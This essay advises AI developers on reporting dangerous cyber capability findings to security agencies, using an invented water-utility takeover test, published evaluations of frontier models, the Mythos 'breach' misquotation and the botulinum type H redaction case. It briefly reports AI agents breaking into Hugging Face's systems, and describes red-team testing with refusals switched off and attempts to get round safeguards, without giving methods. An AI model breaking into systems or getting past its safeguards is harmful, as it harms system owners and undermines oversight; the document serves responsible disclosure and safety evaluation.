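| Claim | Yes, as a general idea | Almost none | Until everybody knows it | Mostly, from published tests | Low |
| Measured results | No, they describe one model and one test | Little, though they show that a specialised harness is worth building | Until better models appear | Similar results are public | Low |
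| Description of the task | Partly, as utilities resemble one another | Little, unless it lists the steps between start and goal | Years | Mostly | Low for the start and goal, medium for the steps |
| Elicitation | Yes for models, partly for targets | Weeks | Until models no longer need it | The ordinary engineering is, the expertise isn't | High for the expertise |
| Exploit | Yes, wherever the product is in use | Weeks | Until operators install the repair | Not as far as the developer knows | High until then |
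| Details of the target | Yes, wherever the product is in use | Much of the search for the flaws | Until operators install the repair | The product is well known, the flaws aren't | High until then |

Some researchers would give the elicitation a lower grade, and have published their own harnesses. Happe and Cito argued that the offensive ability in their tests comes from the models, since their harness, Cochise, does so little, and that criminals usually take ready-made attack tools instead of building their own. This is convincing for a minimal harness, but less so for one that raises the number of successes from 0 to 6 in 20 attempts. A harness that someone else has finished is also a ready-made tool.

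Singer and colleagues released Incalmo, which can plainly do more, arguing that tools for both attack and defence have historically helped defenders more. They also told leading AI companies their results so the companies could watch for such uses. Their argument depends on defenders getting the tool, and publication made it available to everybody. If a developer secretly sends its harness to one security agency, defenders such as water utilities don't benefit unless the agency tests their networks or passes the harness on.

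Parts with low grades can also combine into something more revealing. Suppose the task description mentions that the product is common among water utilities, and the results include the month its vendor last updated it. A reader who knows the market could work out the product's name. After grading the parts separately, the developer should therefore read through everything it plans to send as if it were one document.

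### A score that hints at the technique

An attacker could learn from the 0 in 20 result without a specialised harness that they need one and that it is worth building. Thurnherr warned that leaked evaluation results can steer competitors or malicious actors towards research they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. The developer should still report the totals with and without the harness, because otherwise the agency might believe that anybody with access to the model could take over a utility, and misjudge which attackers to worry about.

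A breakdown of results by harness component would be more revealing. Testers often remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. If successes fell from 6 to 1 without a certain component, anyone who read that result would know what to build first. The agency doesn't need the breakdown to set a risk class, so the developer can grade it as elicitation even though it consists only of numbers. Sub-scores named after particular techniques should be treated the same way.

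### A detection signature that doubles as a recipe

A detection signature is a pattern that monitoring software looks for, such as a certain message arriving at the remote-access product. If the pattern describes the input that triggers a flaw, anyone who reads it learns much of the exploit. In terms of the four questions, this signature works against every user of the product, saves attackers days of searching, stays useful until operators install the repair and isn't available elsewhere. It should get the same grade as the exploit, even though its purpose is defensive. It may be riskier to release than a patch, which can also show attackers where a flaw was but at least repairs it.

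The developer can often write a different signature that describes what happens after a successful break-in, for example a remote-access account that suddenly starts changing pump settings. This signature reveals the attacker's aim but little about how the attacker got in. It also causes more false alarms, since engineers sometimes change pump settings too. The developer can release a signature for the trigger when the vendor releases its repair, or share it earlier with a small number of monitoring teams.

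Neither type would catch every attack by a capable model. In the national laboratory's water plant test, one of the harness's ready-made tools sometimes failed. In one run, Claude noticed this and used another known technique for the same step. A signature based only on the original tool would have missed the substitute, but one based on the final effect might have caught both.

### A computing budget

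The cost of $400 per attempt is mostly harmless to share, because a reader learns very little about the method from a total alone. The agency can divide it by the success rate of 0.30 to get an average of about $1,300 per successful attack. A reader could also use it to estimate how much text the model processed and whether the attack was short or long, but only roughly, because cost depends heavily on the model. With the same harness and the same test network, Happe and Cito paid an average of $1.75 an hour for one model and $21.35 for the other. Successful attacks with Incalmo cost at most $15.

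A breakdown of the budget by stage could help an attacker. Cochise labels each model call with the step that prompted it, so researchers can see, for instance, what share of the money went on revising the plan. If the hypothetical developer reported that the model spent $300 of its $400 on one stage of the attack, an attacker would know which stage was hard and where to put human experts. The developer can send the total and withhold the breakdown along with the elicitation details.

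The total can also mislead the agency because it leaves out the cost of building the harness. An attacker who has access to the model but no suitable harness can't buy a successful attack for $1,300. The plain harness succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below about 16 per cent (again by Wilson's method) and may be close to zero. The developer should therefore also report roughly how many weeks of skilled work the successful harness took to build. This helps the agency judge who could afford the attack without revealing how the harness works.

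## Writing an aggregate judgement the agency can use

A developer can include every low-graded part of its finding in an aggregate judgement: the claim, the totals, the start and goal of the task, and the overall cost. These are enough for several of the agency's decisions. AI companies often publish much less, omitting facts that wouldn't help an attacker.

### A judgement on the water utility

The developer in the invented water utility example needs a few facts beyond its 6 successes in 20 attempts. Suppose it also gave the task to its previous model and to two human specialists, then repeated the test with the safeguards it plans to release. It could write:

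> Without human help, our model took control of a simulated, undefended water utility in 6 of 20 attempts (30 per cent; 95 per cent interval 15 to 52). It started outside the network and used a harness that took us six weeks to build. Our previous model succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts with the same harness. With an ordinary harness, the new model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. We have not tested the model on a real utility. Each attempt cost $400 in computing, or about $1,333 per success. Two specialists needed four days for the same task. We switched off the model's refusals for these tests. With the planned safeguards, it refused all 20 times, but we spent only two days looking for ways around the safeguards. We have moderate confidence that the model could take control of similar undefended utilities. Every success relied on two flaws in another company's software, which that company is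 repairing. We would lower our assessment if the model failed after the repair, and raise it if the model succeeded with an ordinary harness or against a defended network.

This invented judgement gives the exact ability, the conditions, the numbers of attempts and successes, the cost, a comparison with people and an earlier model, the state of the safeguards, the developer's confidence, and what would change the conclusion. It contains no prompts, exploits or product names.

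Writers of an aggregate judgement can easily forget to state which safeguards were in place. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. The researchers gave several older models questions that measure potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

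An agency that saw only the knowledge scores would have rated the two models equally dangerous. If it had seen only the compliance rates, it wouldn't have known how much harm o1 could do once somebody got past its safeguards or stole the model.

### The arithmetic

Twenty attempts is a small test, so luck could have changed the result considerably. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible success rates. With p for the observed rate (0.30), n for the number of attempts (20) and z for 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence, the range is:

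(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The centre comes to 0.332 and the margin to 0.187, which gives a range of about 15 to 52 per cent. The simpler formula that many people use, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails on small tests. For the ordinary harness's result of 0 out of 20, it would give a range from 0 to 0, as if the developer had proved that the attack never works.

Sixty more attempts at the same success rate would cost $24,000 and narrow the range to about 21 to 41 per cent. The agency would learn nothing from them about a defended utility, because the range accounts only for chance and not for the differences between a simulation and a real utility, which may well matter more.

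An attacker who makes five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). That chance is 54 per cent at the low end of the range and 97 per cent at the high end, so an official who reads "very likely" should know that success could be only slightly more likely than failure.

Five attempts on the same real utility probably wouldn't be independent. The first might alert the staff, who could block the rest, or it might teach the attacker something useful. Attempts on five different utilities are closer to independent, provided they all use the vulnerable software. The developer can leave the 83 per cent out of its judgement and let the agency calculate its own figure for the attacker it has in mind.

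The average cost of $1,333 per success (400 ÷ 0.30) is just as uncertain. It could be anywhere from $770 to $2,750, not counting the six weeks of work on the harness.

The comparison with the previous model is weaker than it looks. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as 6 to 1 would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). This is one reason for the developer to claim only moderate confidence.

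### What "can attack utilities" leaves out

Suppose the developer had written only that its model "can attack utilities". "Attack" could mean anything from scanning a network to controlling the pumps, and "can" could mean the model succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts or in 19. "Utilities" includes electricity and gas companies, which the developer never tested.

An agency might warn the whole energy sector, or do nothing because it couldn't tell whom to warn. An official who sets risk classes wouldn't know that the previous model had succeeded at the same attack once. Someone allocating a defence budget wouldn't know whether a small gang could afford the attack, or that the gang would first need a specialised harness.

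The developer would gain almost no secrecy in return. The omitted facts all had low grades.

### Thresholds without figures

AI companies often report on a dangerous ability by announcing whether a model has reached a threshold they defined in advance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* treats this as the minimum companies should disclose, and recommends that they consider publishing the raw scores too.

OpenAI made three such statements about its model GPT-6 Astra within four weeks. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

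On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not "rule out" this level, citing preliminary tests and expert assessments but giving no figures. By 18 August, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet it.

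The first statement was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and to monitor the model for risky actions. A security agency would have learned little from that statement alone. OpenAI attributed its doubt to strong results, but "cannot rule out" could equally describe a model that testers had barely examined.

The September statement gives evidence without the attack methods. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

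OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system, but it named the software that the 20 newer flaws came from. This gives readers a clue to where the two unreported flaws might be. A developer should check for this kind of clue before it publishes even a short judgement.

Outsiders still can't follow the reasoning from this evidence to the threshold. The first condition requires "many" systems and no human help, whereas OpenAI describes expert-led assessments of one browser and one operating system. It doesn't say how much the experts helped, how many attempts Astra needed or what those attempts cost. OpenAI may have good answers, but an agency would have to ask for them.

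Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk: CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

"Treating" describes the company's choice of protections, so an official can't tell from it whether tests had demonstrated the ability or Anthropic was just being careful. The same label can also cover considerably different models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 as well, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An agency needs that qualification as much as the label. Anthropic publishes more detail in its system cards, the long reports that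 accompany its models.

### Figures without methods

AISI has published more informative judgements without revealing how to carry out an attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

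AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These measures of partial progress are useful because a model that regularly fails near the end is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at the start.

The same page shows how to report a failure. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the result didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Without that explanation, a water utility might have underestimated its risk.

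AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the success rates from this test, mentioned earlier, as 6 of 10 on "The Last Ones" and 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower". The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement alone, since more than a third of the time, two equally able models would differ by at least that much. The "Cooling Tower" result strengthens the case because no model had completed that simulation before.

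The table compares AISI's first judgement with OpenAI's September statement.

| Element | AISI on Mythos Preview | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ability | Takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps | Finds unknown flaws in hardened software and writes working exploits |
| Conditions | Network access provided, no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms | Hardened targets, with experts leading some assessments |
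| Attempts and successes | 3 of 10 | 100 per cent on one test; no counts for the expert-led assessments |
| Cost | Up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) per attempt; no price | Far fewer output tokens than the previous model on the newer flaws; no price |
| Comparison | 20 hours for people; 16 steps for the next best model | The previous model; no human time |
| State of the safeguards | Not given | Benchmark results reflect special access for defenders, not the ordinary product |
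| Confidence | Limits explained in words, no interval | "We now believe" |
| What would change the conclusion | No explicit list, but plans to test defended networks | Not given |

AISI rightly left out its prompts and harness. It could, with little risk, have included confidence intervals for its success rates, the cost in dollars and the state of the safeguards. By Wilson's method, the 3 of 10 result is compatible with a true success rate of 11 to 60 per cent, and the 6 of 10 result with 31 to 83 per cent.

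A reader can roughly estimate the cost. Anthropic charged early partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. At those prices, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, each success would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. That range is too wide to show which attackers could afford the attack, and AISI could have given a single figure instead.

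AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also gives a good example of a figure that would lose nearly all its meaning without the conditions attached to it. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's test, run in AISI's own setup with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI warned that this token limit understates what the newest models can do.

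### How a test of classified systems became a "breach"

A conclusion can be misunderstood when it circulates without its conditions, as happened in June 2026. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing of the Senate banking committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. IBTimes UK reported that Rudd had told Warner in a private briefing about an authorised test on government networks. Warner cited the example to argue for testing advanced models before release.

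The Economist quoted Warner accurately but without caveats. Social media users then turned his words into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The NSA had made no public statement. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that taking the quotation literally would be a mistake, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". He regretted not adding caveats.

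Professional writers also changed the claim. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's in its headline and moved the hearing to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Straight Arrow debunked the breach but still took Warner's comments to suggest that Mythos had accessed classified systems much faster than people could have. It also listed allied countries' loss of access to Mythos among the harms caused by the confusion, but the government had ordered that restriction on 12 June, before the quotation spread.

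On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a different account. The official said Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using Mythos to secure important software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to NDTV.

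This correction was also incomplete. It came from a single anonymous official and included no claim that Mythos had compromised a real system, as Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. But the official didn't deny that Mythos had exploited the flaws, either then or later. The public didn't learn how serious the flaws were or what access the testers had given the model. Warner may have exaggerated, or may have been describing a later stage of the test.

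An agency's next step depends on whether a model has only found flaws or has also broken in. The agency should repair the flaws in either case, but after a break-in it also has to ask what an enemy with a similar model may already have taken. Epoch AI, a research organisation, likewise warned against conflating finding a flaw with developing an exploit when it examined Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

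Developers can make a judgement harder to misunderstand by stating in one sentence the last stage of the attack that the model completed, the main conditions under which it did so, and the next stage that it failed or that nobody tested. The usual stages are finding a flaw, writing an exploit, getting in and taking control. Developers should state their confidence in a separate sentence, just as American intelligence analysts state confidence separately from likelihood.

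The following sentence follows this rule, fits the official's account, and is short enough for a general to say in a briefing and a senator to repeat: "In an authorised test, Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours, but this does not show that it could exploit them in that time."

Officials will probably pass the hypothetical judgement on in conversation, so it needs a spoken version too. The developer could supply one: "In a simulation without defenders, our model took control of a water utility in 6 of 20 attempts, but we haven't tested it on a real one." Someone could still shorten this to "AI can take over water utilities", but the agency could then correct them with the original sentence.

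## Redacting a report so that it can still be judged

An official who sets a model's risk class needs at least a redacted report, because the official has to judge the test as well as its result. Elicitation is the hardest part to redact, because an attacker would want much of the material that proves the testers did it well.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what AI developers should disclose in public reports about tests for dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. They thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

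| Group | Criteria | What the reader learns | Where the standard allows for sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would settle the matter, and what a test item looks like | The example item |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many items there were, who wrote the answers and how graders worked | Grading instructions; the example prompt for an automated grader |
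| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they brought out its ability | Ways around safeguards; elicitation techniques |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions | None |
| Baseline | 5 | How people or other models did | None |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind and who disagreed | Sensitive points in a disagreement |

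No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Those on human graders, for instance, don't apply if a model did the grading. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point where it gives only the required minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion. The points measure only the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the report lets readers see what is wrong with it.

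Information about most of these criteria doesn't help an attacker. The developer in the invented water utility example can say that its safety team had ten days to consider the results, and that one of its four testers thought the simulation was too easy. Both facts help an agency judge how carefully the developer worked.

For the example item, the standard lets a developer black out most of a dangerous question and its answer if the rest still shows how complex the task is. The example that McCaslin and colleagues provide omits a pathogen's name and replaces four steps of a protocol with a note that they run to about 600 words. It also places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader learns that the test demanded a long, specific answer and that the example is typical, but gets no usable instructions.

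Developers should also say which safeguards were active, whether the testers tried to get around them, and how hard they tried. Developers may leave out the testers' methods if they have given them to at least one outside party.

For full marks on elicitation, a developer must describe its techniques in great detail, with example prompts if possible. If only sensitive details would prove that the testers tried hard enough, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an attestation, a statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld material. They deduct no points for omitting a detail if the report confirms that such a party received that specific detail. Developers can also use attestations for hazardous information that the standard doesn't mention, such as a breakdown of results by harness component.

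They usually suggest a government AI institute as the independent party. This suits a public report, but a developer that wants to keep the method from a security agency may have to choose someone else, because CAISI, for example, works with the intelligence agencies.

### Describing elicitation by kind and effort

An agency has two questions about elicitation: whether the testers tried hard enough to find the model's full ability, and whether a real attacker would go to the same trouble. A developer can answer both by describing the kind of elicitation, the effort behind it and the gain it produced. The invented report could include this paragraph:

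> We built the harness specifically for attacks on industrial networks. Two engineers spent six weeks on it and tried nine versions on a separate practice network before the test. The model had a command line but no web search. We gave it no extra training, and nobody helped it during an attempt. We ran 20 attempts, each limited to 12 hours and $500, and counted every one. The model succeeded in 6. With an ordinary public harness and the same limits, it succeeded in 0 of 20.

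An official can tell from this that the developer made a serious effort and didn't tailor the harness to the test network. To get the harness, an attacker would need two skilled engineers for six weeks, or a stolen copy.

The words "counted every one" matter because if the developer had made five attempts at a time and reported only the best, the model would have appeared to succeed about 83 per cent of the time instead of 30. STREAM therefore asks how testers selected among a model's answers, and what limits they set on its time and the amount of text it could process.

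Vaguer wording would hide almost as much from the agency as from an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers learn much less from the phrase "custom fine-tuning" than from the type of data and the methods used. "We used a custom harness" is just as uninformative. If even the kind of harness would reveal the technique, the developer should state only the harness's purpose, as in the paragraph above, and rely on the weeks of work and the difference in results to show that it mattered.

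### Before and after

The developer can treat the rest of its hypothetical report in the same way. The full version keeps the dangerous material in appendices, which makes it easier to remove.

| Part of the finding | Full version | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | "The harness supplied our specialists' instructions for each stage. Appendix C contains the instructions and prompts." | "We built the harness for this kind of attack in six weeks. [Removal 1: instructions and prompts, 31 pages]" |
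| Exploit and target | "The model entered through Product X, version 3.2, using the two flaws in Appendix D." | "The model entered through another company's software, using two flaws that the company is repairing. [Removal 2: product, version and flaws, 4 pages]" |
| Example of a run | "Appendix E contains the log of attempt 7." | "Attempt 7, a typical success, took five hours and 212 commands. The model recovered from two errors without help. [Removal 3: commands and output, 88 pages]" |
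| Safeguards | "The model refused every time, although we tried the 12 approaches in Appendix F." | "The model refused every time, although two testers spent two days on 12 ways around its safeguards. [Removal 4: the approaches, 6 pages]" |
| Result with the ordinary harness | "0 of 20" | "0 of 20" |

The developer removes the 12 approaches even though they all failed, because some of them might work on another company's model. As with the computing budget, it gives the length of attempt 7 but doesn't break it down by stage.

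An agency that reads "The model used [REDACTED] to enter [REDACTED]" can't learn what type of weakness the model exploited or whether anyone is fixing it. A developer can also redact too little, by covering text with a black box but leaving the words in the file, where anyone can copy them out. The developer should delete the words and check file names, screenshots and captions for the product's name.

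### Why the failures with the ordinary harness must stay in

The developer may want to cut the 0 of 20 figure because it gives attackers a hint. But without that figure, an agency that checked the claim would probably conclude it was false.

Suppose the NSA uses its early access to the model to run its own test. It doesn't have the purpose-built harness, so it uses an ordinary one and gets 0 successes in 20 attempts. At the reported success rate of 30 per cent, the chance of 20 failures in 20 attempts is about 1 in 1,250 (0.7²⁰). Even at 15 per cent, the low end of the plausible range, it is only about 4 per cent. If the report had given only the success rate, officials could reasonably decide that the developer had exaggerated, and put the model in too low a risk class.

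If the report includes the developer's 0 successes in 20 attempts, the same test supports it. One or two successes would also be consistent with it, because 20 failures can't rule out a low success rate. Six successes would be an important disagreement, because they would mean that attackers don't need the special harness.

This check works only if both sides use the same ordinary harness, which the developer can name if it is public. McCaslin and colleagues accept a name as a sufficient description of open-source tools, such as an agent from Inspect, AISI's testing framework. The agency can then repeat half of the experiment exactly, without receiving anything hazardous. This would not directly test the 6 successes, but it would expose a developer that had tested the ordinary harness carelessly or invented the comparison.

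STREAM gives another reason to keep the figure. It asks developers to report results under major alternative conditions, or to say they didn't test any, partly because testers have an incentive to publish only the condition that suits them.

### Rules for removals

An agency can't see what a developer has redacted, so it needs some assurance that the developer removed an attack method and not something merely embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem for independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. It recommends that the company read the evaluators' report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and would state whether any removal is material to their conclusions.

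They cite a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a model for when redaction should be permitted. Under it, a company could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Practice has been looser. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their report discussed how significant its redactions were, but the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four AI companies, doesn't mark each place where context was removed. Charnock and colleagues conclude that clear commitments about disclosure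 matter more than longer reports.

Their rules depend on one organisation writing the report and another asking for removals. A developer that reports its own finding does both, and also decides whether a removal affects the conclusion. Readers have little reason to trust its judgement on this unless an outsider has compared the full and redacted versions. Some developers will already have a suitable outsider. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using qualified external evaluators.

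California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets rules on redaction for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model, and the largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Developers may redact these reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

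These rules cover published documents, so they don't bind a developer that writes privately to the NSA. The developer could still adopt them as a minimum and also say whether each removal affects the conclusion, which SB 53 doesn't require. SB 53 also lets developers cite trade secrets and public safety without separating the two, but a developer should say which concern applies to each removal because an agency has to treat them differently. An agency can protect a trade secret by promising not to show it to competitors, but that promise wouldn't stop the agency from using an attack method itself.

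California's law was not written to stop agencies from reusing attack methods. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the state may pass reports of critical safety incidents to federal bodies after "strongly" considering the risks to security. A developer that withholds a method from the NSA should therefore also leave it out of its incident reports to California.

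Under these rules, the developer would attach a note to each gap in the invented report. The note for Removal 2 might read:

> We removed four pages that name a product and its version and describe two flaws in it. We did this for public safety, since anyone could use the flaws against any organisation that runs the product. The removal affects the conclusion because all six successes relied on these flaws, and readers can't confirm from this report that the flaws exist. We will keep the full text for at least five years, and the product's vendor also has it. We will reconsider this removal once most customers have installed the repair.

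Numbering each removal lets an official ask about one without revisiting the others. The line describing the removal's effect is the most useful to the agency because it shows which parts of the conclusion the agency must take on trust.

### What redaction cost in the botulinum toxin case

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had recognised seven types, A to G, which they distinguish mainly by which antitoxin neutralises them. The California team, led by Stephen Arnon, had tested a sample from a sick baby and found bacteria that produced both type B and a second toxin, which they called type H and which the available antitoxins didn't seem to stop.

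*Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014) describes in words how parts of the gene differ from known ones, but doesn't include its sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual requirement to deposit such data. The team wanted to prevent anyone from making the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota.

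The papers' two important claims were that the toxin was a new type and that existing treatments didn't work against it. Other scientists couldn't check either one. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that nobody could critically evaluate the discovery without the materials, as NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported. He said that with the genetic material, his laboratory could have produced, purified and properly studied the toxin. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected the toxin was a hybrid of known types. He said even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests, which couldn't identify patients poisoned by the new toxin.

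The government couldn't check the claims either. It stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack, and officials wanted the bacteria to test whether the stockpile would work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for them in 2011. In 2012, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that, without a live strain, he would "simply declare defeat" over a potentially serious vulnerability. The CDC received the bacteria in January 2014.

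Arnon's department told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision to withhold the sequence, but later retracted this. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) then stated in the journal that the agencies had not recommended withholding it. Readers had therefore received a wrong reason for the redaction as well as an incomplete paper.

When the CDC and the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin, a combination of type A and type B antitoxins blocked it completely. The antitoxin licensed in the United States at the time worked in both mice and cell cultures, CIDRAP reported in June 2015. The gene was a hybrid, with regions similar to types A and F. For about 20 months after publication, readers had been left with a warning that the toxin was untreatable, although existing treatments could stop it.

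The original team's research antitoxin did fail, even at a ratio of 595 to 1, whereas later researchers succeeded with a combination of antitoxins at ratios between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1, according to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's work, guessed that the Californians had also used an older military antitoxin that had lost potency. The reassuring result should also be reported with its conditions, because *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. The toxin's name also remains in dispute, and *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021) still calls it type H.

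The missing sequence caused only part of the delay. Testing whether the antitoxin worked required the toxin, so the sequence alone wouldn't have been enough. Johnson's letter also questioned whether the team had checked that its antitoxins were effective. The team could have reported such a check without helping anyone make a weapon. Like the result with the ordinary harness, it was a test condition that readers needed in order to interpret a failure.

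In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013), the biosecurity experts Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues commended the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. They knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. But they asked who would count as a responsible scientist, how the data would survive for later generations and when the secrecy would end. Preservation was a real concern because Arnon feared hackers and public-records requests, and his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

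After the retest, Paul Keim, who co-wrote the editorial, still thought the redacted paper was a good solution, but argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially with other laboratories. Instead, scientists had to work it out again from the bacteria. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, once they knew from the CDC's early results that type A antitoxin worked. Keim suggested having a neutral third party hold such data, or requiring its release after a set time.

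Confidential sharing can run into legal trouble. Casadevall and colleagues recalled that in 2011, US government advisers recommended removing the genetic changes from two papers on bird flu. The advisers then learned that this wasn't feasible, partly because of export controls, and that the papers had to be published in full or not at all. Both were published in full. An AI developer that plans to show withheld material to selected recipients, especially foreign ones, should ask a lawyer about export rules before promising them access.

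A reviewer of the botulinum work had proposed waiting a year or two for countermeasures and then publishing everything. That would have avoided a paper that readers couldn't check, but delayed the warning. The hypothetical developer can send its redacted report now and attach a separate end date to each removal. The date for the product and its flaws depends on when the vendor repairs them. Nobody will repair the harness, so the developer could repeat the test every six months with an ordinary harness and release the instructions when they no longer affect the result.

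## Deciding who needs the full technical detail

Some organizations need more than a redacted report because they use part of the attack method to stop attacks. Vendors use it to fix a flaw, monitoring teams use it to watch for an attack, and companies that make DNA to order need something to compare with customers' sequences. An agency that is warning utilities or setting a risk class doesn't need this detail. A developer can therefore send the full technical detail to the organizations that will use it to stop an attack, and tell the agency that it has been sent.

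A recipient qualifies for the full technical detail if it can name the repair it will make and can't make it with less information. A repair is any change that stops or exposes the attack. A security agency such as the NSA could qualify as the vendor if it maintained the affected software. If it only runs the software on its own networks, it is a customer and needs the patch or a temporary workaround.

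Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, already works much like this. It sends its detailed reports to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). By default it refuses third parties' requests for early access, even from organisations affected by the flaw, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Other Google staff don't normally see the reports early either, unless the flaw is in a Google product.

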